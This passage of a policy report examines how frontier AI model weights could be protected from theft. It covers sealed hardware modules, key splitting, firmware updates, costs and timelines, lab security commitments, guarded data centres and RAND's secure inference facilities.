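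The public demonstration provides little evidence about security on real hardware. It runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The broker released the key when Siddique presented an approved software hash and refused when he presented a different one. The standard's 91 tests also passed, but they use made-up processor certificates and don't verify GPU signatures. OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

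On real hardware, the standard would share the weaknesses of other TEE systems. As Pogorelec points out, a broker can't detect that a signature was made with an extracted key, and an approved program could still export the weights.

### Who holds the weight key

Gekker and colleagues want designers to decide early who generates, holds and replaces the keys, because the choice has policy consequences. If the chip vendor holds them, one corrupt insider or government order could expose the models of all its customers. If a cloud provider holds them, the keys, the encrypted weights and the machines are all in one company's hands, and a thief needs nothing else. The lab is the natural holder because it made the weights, but its employees are among the people most likely to steal the weights.

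The three could instead share the key so that any two can recover it. In a method invented by Adi Shamir, the key is the starting height of a straight line, and each party gets one other point on the line. Take the key 9 and a line that rises by 5 at each step, with numbers starting again from 0 after 16:

| Holder | Step | Height | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | 1 | 9 + 5 | 14 |
| Lab | 2 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 2 |
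| Cloud provider | 3 | 9 + 15 = 24 | 7 |

Together, the vendor and the lab can work out that the line rises by 5 at each step, since 14 + 5 = 19, which wraps round to 2. One step back from 14 gives the key, 9. The lab alone knows only one point, and a line through that point could start at any of the 17 possible values, so the lab can learn nothing about the key from its share alone. Real systems use the same method with numbers about as large as the key.

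Splitting the key into shares stops any one party from stealing it, but any two can still steal it together. The lab can prevent the other two from acting without it by requiring its own share every time, plus one from either of the others.

| Who colludes | Vendor holds the key | Any two of three | Lab plus one other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor alone | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| Lab custodian alone | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
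| Cloud provider alone | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Vendor and cloud provider | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped |
| Vendor and lab custodian | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Cloud provider and lab custodian | Stopped | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Under the stricter rule, nobody can recover the key if the lab loses its share, whereas under the ordinary two-of-three scheme the other two holders still can.

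The table assumes that the parties combine their shares only inside a genuine module. If they did this on the cloud provider's server, its administrators could copy the complete key. A dishonest vendor might also collect the other two parties' shares by certifying a fake module and asking them to send their shares to it, so both need to check the list of enrolled modules. None of this protects a readable copy of the weights that the lab still has from training.

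### Installing a fix

Attestation complicates updates because it is meant to detect any change in the code. Suppose version 7 of the firmware has a flaw and the manufacturer releases version 8. The new code has a different hash, so the module fails attestation until the owner approves the new hash. Version 7 still has a valid signature, so an attacker who controls the host could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. This is called a rollback attack.

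A version counter prevents this. The chip has a row of fuses, and burning one permanently raises the lowest version it will run. An update might go like this:

1. The operator stops sending requests to the module, and the module erases its weight key.
2. The module checks the signature on version 8, installs it and restarts.
3. The owner checks the new hash and sends the weight key again. The encrypted weights can stay where they are.
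4. If version 8 works properly, the owner tells the module to burn the next fuse, and version 7 can never run again.

Burning the fuse earlier would close the gap sooner. But if version 8 turned out to be faulty, the operator couldn't return to version 7, and the manufacturer would have to re-release the old code as version 9. During the gap, the owner can at least refuse to send keys to any module still running version 7. The module should also tie any key it stores to the hash of its current firmware, so an older version can't recover the key.

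### Who may sign an update

Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature. This stops the host from installing its own code, but the manufacturer can still sign firmware that exports weights. The owner would see an unfamiliar hash, but this helps only if the owner knows what the new code does and doesn't simply approve every hash the manufacturer announces.

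A module could instead require signatures from two of three parties, such as the manufacturer, the lab and an independent testing company. Each would compile the published source code and sign the update only if its result matched. The extra review would delay urgent fixes. To limit the damage, the module could let any one signer suspend the release of weight keys, while still requiring two to install new code. A dishonest signer could then interrupt the service but couldn't steal the model.

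If firmware requires only one signature and the signing key leaks, the manufacturer can recover only if the factory put a second public key in the chip's fuses and the matching private key was stored offline. The manufacturer uses this spare private key to sign an order that permanently disables the leaked key, then signs and releases new firmware with the spare. Owners stop sending weight keys until each module has installed the new firmware and passed attestation again.

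A thief who reaches the module first could sign firmware with the highest possible version number and burn all the fuses, after which the module would reject every legitimate update. To prevent this, the chip should raise the counter only one step at a time and require the owner's approval for each step. The thief's firmware would still have an unapproved hash, so it wouldn't receive new keys, provided that unchangeable code on the chip calculates the hash. Firmware that calculated its own hash could report the approved version's hash instead.

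### Retirement

A retired module may no longer hold any weights, but it still has its identity key. A buyer could spend months extracting that key in a laboratory, then use it to impersonate a working module. Before the module leaves the building, the developer should remove it from its list of accepted modules, erase its keys and destroy the chip. If a technician records the module as destroyed but sells it, the buyer gets a key that no owner accepts.

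A thief who recorded all the module's traffic and later extracted its identity key still couldn't recover the weight key sent in a direct exchange. The identity key only signed the messages, and after the exchange both sides deleted the temporary private keys needed to decrypt the weight key.

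## What stands between the proposals and frontier labs

No secure weight modules are on sale today. A manufacturer would have to design one, produce it in quantity and persuade labs to buy it instead of a faster or more flexible chip. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which leaves two to three years. The group expects that, on the present path, AI will begin automating AI research before SL5 is available. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

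### What must come before the chip

Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, and that a buyer can't influence a chip maker's plans retroactively. Some decisions have to come before the chip's architecture is designed, while other work can continue during manufacture or never affects the chip.

| Work | Needed before | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the permitted operations | Architecture | Training needs a rewritable weight store, and inference doesn't |
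| Designing the output interface | Architecture | The model and the chip may both have to change to suit it |
| Planning the formal proof | Architecture | Engineers can't easily add a proof to a finished design |
| Deciding who holds keys and signs updates | Tapeout | The chip's fuses and start-up code must match the rules |
| Encrypting memory and links | Tapeout | Full speed requires dedicated circuits |
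| Designing the circuit that erases keys | Tapeout | Part of it sits on the chip |
| Designing the outer enclosure and cooling | Assembly | They depend on the chip's size and heat, but the chip need not change |
| Building the egress limiter | Use | It is separate equipment |

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took nine months to develop, about half the usual time, so an ordinary design takes roughly 18 months. The other durations in this timeline are assumptions, chosen to show how delays add up.

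| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the specification | 6 months | 12 months |
| Design the chip, up to tapeout | 9 months | 18 months |
| Make the first chips, test them and fix faults | 6 months | 12 months |
| Produce in quantity and install | 6 months | 12 months |
| Total | 27 months | 54 months |

A project started in December 2026 would finish in March 2029 in the fast case and June 2031 in the slow case. To have chips in service by the end of 2028, even a fast project would need a complete specification by March 2027. A slow project aiming for the end of 2029 would have needed one by June 2026.

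In either case, there is not enough time to finish the research on enclosures and output interfaces. The hardened accelerator in the draft SL5 standard is more likely to meet the deadline, because its requirements are already written and it relies on the surrounding network to handle the output problem.

Labs would also still own older, unprotected chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips stay useful for 2.7 to 3.9 years. On that estimate, if protected chips arrived in March 2029, labs would keep using the older ones for frontier work until sometime between late 2031 and early 2033. Rapid growth would shorten the exposure. A lab that doubled its computing capacity every year and bought only protected chips would have half its capacity protected after one year and three quarters after two, even if it retired no old chips. It could move its most sensitive model to the new chips first.

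### Why a lab might not buy one

Only a few companies make accelerators for frontier AI. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), this weakens buyers' bargaining position when they ask for security features. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to put such features into purchase contracts, but a lab competing for scarce chips may not want to add conditions. Manufacturers would find it harder to refuse if several labs asked for the same features. If one large manufacturer adopted a feature, it would reach much of the industry.

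Labs also use several kinds of chip, often in other companies' data centres. Anthropic uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so it would need secure versions of all three, from manufacturers with separate schedules. Where a cloud company owns the hardware, it would also have to be persuaded to install the secure chips. Cloud companies rent the same machines to many customers, and a chip that can only run sealed models is harder to rent out.

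If security makes each accelerator 10% slower, a lab needs about 111,000 of them to do the work of 100,000. At an assumed $40,000 each, the extra accelerators would cost about $440 million. Futurum Group, a technology research firm, expects businesses to reject many security tools that use GPU time.

A secure module that arrived late would lose more speed to its outdated hardware than to its security features. According to VentureBeat, a rack of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs performs 3.6 exaflops of low-precision inference (3.6 billion billion operations a second), compared with 1.44 for the previous generation. A secure module with last-generation performance would therefore run at 40% of the speed of a current rack, even if its security features didn't slow it at all. This favours adding protection to mainstream chips over selling a separate secure product, unless the separate product can keep up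 with Nvidia's release schedule.

The initial market is also small. If a purpose-built chip costs $500 million to design, that adds $50,000 to the price of each chip when 10,000 are made, but only $500 when a million are made. An existing GPU in a sealed enclosure avoids most of this cost, because ordinary customers have already paid for the chip's design. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) proposes two measures that could help a purpose-built chip: using AI to make custom chips cheaper and quicker to design, and setting up a clearinghouse so that defence projects can reuse one another's designs.

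A secure chip also loses value faster than an ordinary one. When a newer GPU arrives, a lab can move the old one from training to inference, rent it out or sell it. An inference-only module can't be used for training, and its owner should destroy it instead of selling it.

### Who might pay

Labs have a reason to protect models that are so expensive to train, but they don't suffer all the harm from a theft. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war. The backdoor wouldn't reduce the developer's peacetime profits, so the developer has little commercial reason to pay for a defence. Nevo adds that a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't may fall behind. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, makes a similar argument about underinvestment.

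Nevo and IAPS therefore want governments to fund the research. IAPS recommends that DARPA, the US defence research agency, create two programme-manager posts, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain. Nevo also wants the government to share anti-tamper technology it has so far kept to itself, and to set up laboratories where specialists can attack AI hardware.

Nevo's plan for buildings is far more expensive. The government would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't pre-train them. These sites could also house a model in an emergency, if its dangerous abilities were discovered only after training. Full-scale SL5 sites would follow and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nobody appears to have published a comparable cost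 estimate for developing the secure weight module.

A government could instead make labs pay. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven security regimes in American industries such as nuclear power and health care, then compared four options for AI:

- **Binding standards** set by law would achieve the most security, including against states, but would burden companies most.
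- **Authorisation for federal use** would cover only developers that want government business. If the rules were too strict, some would stay away.
- **Industry certification** would draw on companies' expertise, but they would probably agree on weaker rules.
- **Self-regulation** with government help would impose no burden and produce uneven results.

A mandate can require a lab to buy protected chips only if somebody makes them, so research funding would have to come before or alongside any mandate.

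Customers who want a closed model on their own premises may be the most promising early buyers. Confidential computing already makes such deployments possible, and Gekker and colleagues suggest internet providers' equipment close to users as another possible site. A secure weight module would extend this to customers whose physical access to the hardware worries the developer. These customers usually need a fixed model for inference, which suits the module, and they may accept a higher price because they could not otherwise have the model. The developer could make the module a condition of the contract.

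Evidence of demand is still indirect. VentureBeat reports a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were running pilots. The consortium exists to promote the technology, and most organisations buy it to protect their own data. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped AI systems, partly because cloud models raise concerns about data sovereignty. This supports local deployment but doesn't show that customers would pay extra to protect somebody else's weights.

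### Standards a buyer could cite

A lab could negotiate more easily if it could cite a recognised standard in its contract. In the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write that AI data centres have no established security standards of their own. They recommend hardware roots of trust and confidential computing, and leave the security of buildings, staff and the supply chain to separate work. The public comment period on the draft closed on 25 September 2026.

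NIST has also begun work on hardware more generally. *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* (Rekhi, Goren and Guo) summarises a January 2026 meeting about security across the semiconductor industry. The recommendations NIST (2026) released in September include procurement requirements, pilot programmes and partnerships as economic incentives. According to Eclypsium, which sells compliance tools, Congress has also told the Pentagon to set security requirements for the AI it buys, including the underlying hardware.

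The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adapting existing standards until an AI-specific one exists. Thiergart and colleagues do this by writing the draft SL5 standard as additions to a NIST catalogue that many high-security organisations already use. None of this work yet provides a certificate that a lab could require from the maker of a sealed AI accelerator.

### What labs have promised and deployed

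Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the threshold covering AI that can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic plans "moonshot R&D for security", projects that explore ambitious and possibly unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched these projects, but did not say in that update whether any involved sealed hardware.

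Anthropic also thinks this level of capability probably calls for security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. But it lists SL4 as a recommendation for the industry and says it can't commit to such recommendations unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because falling behind less careful companies would be bad for safety.

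The SL5 Task Force wants a higher level of security for similar systems. But even SL4 requires a TEE that resists physical attack, so a lab that fully adopted Anthropic's recommendation would need hardware it can't yet buy.

The protections Anthropic has described in detail mostly control people and networks. In 2024 it published a list of security measures, many already in place, for ASL-3, its safeguards for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this plan, several people must authorise access to weights, the access is temporary, and fake weights serve as bait for intruders. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and said it had added preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. The same month, it revised its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

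Google DeepMind's framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models, according to Gekker and colleagues. Nevo criticized the labs' frameworks in force in 2025 because, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 and OpenAI committed to no specific security measures or benchmarks. Gekker and colleagues say OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring confidential computing to production inference. No frontier lab appears to have announced that it runs a model inside a sealed, tamper-resistant device.

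A sealed module in the data centre can't protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere, so some labs may have simpler problems to fix first. In an undated talk, *Security*, the task force's leader said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops.

### Guarding the building

Thiergart and colleagues put most of the defences around the chip, in nested layers:

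1. **The Red Zone** is a secure area with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, built to rules that US intelligence agencies use for secret material. Windows are banned unless safety codes require them, and so are wireless devices, cameras and microphones. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.
2. **The SL5 Network** runs inside Red Zones and has no connection to the internet. It can link several sites, through two encryption devices from different suppliers at each connection, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.
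3. **The Weight Enclave** is the smaller network inside the SL5 Network for systems that work directly on protected weights, behind the egress limit.
4. **The accelerators** inside the enclave should have the hardware protections that the draft asks manufacturers to add.

When an alarm sounds, guards have five minutes to respond if sensitive material is in the open, or 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Five minutes is long enough to pull a drive out of a server, so the weights on it still need encryption. Cables that leave the Red Zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even if the data they carry is encrypted.

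A lab could set up most of this around chips it already owns, and could start with an egress limit and add the other layers later. But construction also takes years, and Thiergart and colleagues list it among the work that has to start now. IAPS points out that security features are simpler and cheaper to include in a new data centre than to retrofit, so decisions about sites opening in 2028 are about as urgent as decisions about chips.

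Guards and engineers are harder to secure than the building. Staff fill in a background form modelled on the US government's, and those with the highest clearance are screened again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is inherently limited and may require government help. They also question whether a building's certification gives meaningful assurance when the company's own security officer issues it.

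### RAND's secure inference data centres

In August 2026, RAND published a more restrictive design, the secure inference data centre, which is a purpose-built SL5 facility for running finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so an intruder who controls the receiving computer can't send anything back through it. The receiver also can't signal that a message arrived damaged, so the sender has to include extra data for correcting errors.

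A working facility needs a path in for prompts and a path out for answers. Diodes let engineers check each path separately, and they prevent an attacker from using an incoming link to send data out. They don't limit what the answers contain, so the facility still needs controls on its output.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) sets out the design choices behind such a facility. The last column of the table gives the likely practical effect of each choice.

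| Topic | Choice | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Users tolerate delays and interruptions | It can't replace a chatbot that must answer at once |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | New models and fixes arrive rarely |
| Design | Custom and special-purpose | Engineers have less to check but more to build |
| Materials | Restricted deliveries | Spare parts need inspection |
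| Staff | As few on site as possible | Broken hardware waits for repair |

Waiting for repairs need not be a serious problem. At the failure rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training, a site with 1,000 GPUs would have about 90 hardware faults a year. If technicians came every three months, they would find about 22 GPUs out of service, or roughly 2% of the total.

Comer and Young conclude that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". Gekker and colleagues reason similarly about chips. RAND's facility is in effect a building-sized secure weight module, protected by walls and guards instead of a mesh.

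RAND says that these facilities can be built today with proven technologies. This is plausible for the individual parts, since governments have used data diodes and shielded rooms for decades. But RAND also recommends starting the detailed design and building prototypes, so the complete facility has yet to be designed in detail or built. Its most sensitive components need formal verification, which could take a long time. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, and its new claim covers only inference under tight restrictions.

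RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments, and acknowledges that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. The facilities wouldn't protect a lab's training runs or its public service, where most frontier weights are used.

### The case for each side

Supporters of a sealed device point out that a guarded building full of ordinary servers still has a large trusted computing base, which includes every administrator with access. A sealed device has a much smaller one and gives the same protection wherever it is. Gekker and colleagues argue that hardware should enforce the central protections because software or company policy alone is not enough against advanced attackers.

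The guarded-building approach can start with existing chips. It also covers training and protects secrets that a weight module wouldn't hold. These include the research ideas behind a model, which are valuable to a competitor even without the weights. RAND has mapped 44 ways to steal such ideas. Controlled access and vetted staff offer some protection, although an engineer can still memorise an idea and walk out with it, which isn't possible with a terabyte of weights.

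The building and the device are each strong where the other is weak. The building relies on people, whom a state can bribe or threaten, and it protects nothing outside its walls. Nobody has shown that the enclosure the device depends on can withstand an attack by a state, and today's models stay on ordinary hardware for as long as the device is delayed. Three attempted thefts of a 2-terabyte model show how much these weaknesses matter in practice.

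**An insider**, such as an engineer at the lab, might want to sell the weights. In a Weight Enclave, the engineer needs a second person's approval for operations on the weights, and the egress limit makes it very slow to send a copy over the network. But the engineer could still carry out the whole model on a solid-state drive the size of a stick of chewing gum, unless a colleague or a guard noticed. The engineer can't make a readable copy from a sealed module. But an inference-only module doesn't protect the training cluster, so the engineer would copy the weights from there instead.

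An air-gapped enclave would keep out remote attackers, such as those in another country, unless they smuggled in malware, perhaps inside a software update. The egress limit would then give the lab months to find them. But an air-gapped server can't answer requests from the public. On a server that does, the sealed module is the stronger defence because taking over the host doesn't give attackers access to the weights. They could still use the model's answers for distillation.

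Thieves, soldiers or a hostile government could seize a server. If they switch off an ordinary server, they are soon left with only an encrypted file. The danger is greater if they keep it running, or if the raid happens at a customer's site where they control the power and the building. They can then use physical attacks that current TEEs don't cover, and only a tamper-resistant device still protects the weights.

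| Attempted theft | Guarded building with egress limit | Sealed inference module |
|---|---|---|
| Insider at the lab | Slows the theft, but depends on colleagues and searches | Protects deployed copies, but not training copies |
| Remote intruder | Strong if air-gapped, weaker for a public service | Protects the weights, but not against distillation |
| Seized server | Little protection beyond encrypted storage | Protects the weights for as long as the enclosure holds |

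An attacker would therefore have to defeat both the device and the building's security to steal a deployed model from a lab's own data centre. On a customer's premises, the device is the lab's only protection. During training, the lab has only the building's security, unless manufacturers add the protections in the draft SL5 standard to ordinary accelerators.

Egress limits and chip development compete for money and engineers. An egress limit can give a lab with a limited budget some protection within months, whereas contributing to chip development may bring nothing until 2029 or later. But if every lab waits for that reason, the chips designed in 2027 will lack the features that labs want in 2029.

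RAND's pilot facilities could ease this problem by buying the first sealed modules. The facilities need relatively few chips, run fixed software and can tolerate interruptions, so a false alarm or a slow first version would do less harm there than in a commercial service. Guards would protect the weights while engineers learned whether the enclosure worked, and manufacturers would have a customer before the larger labs were ready to buy.
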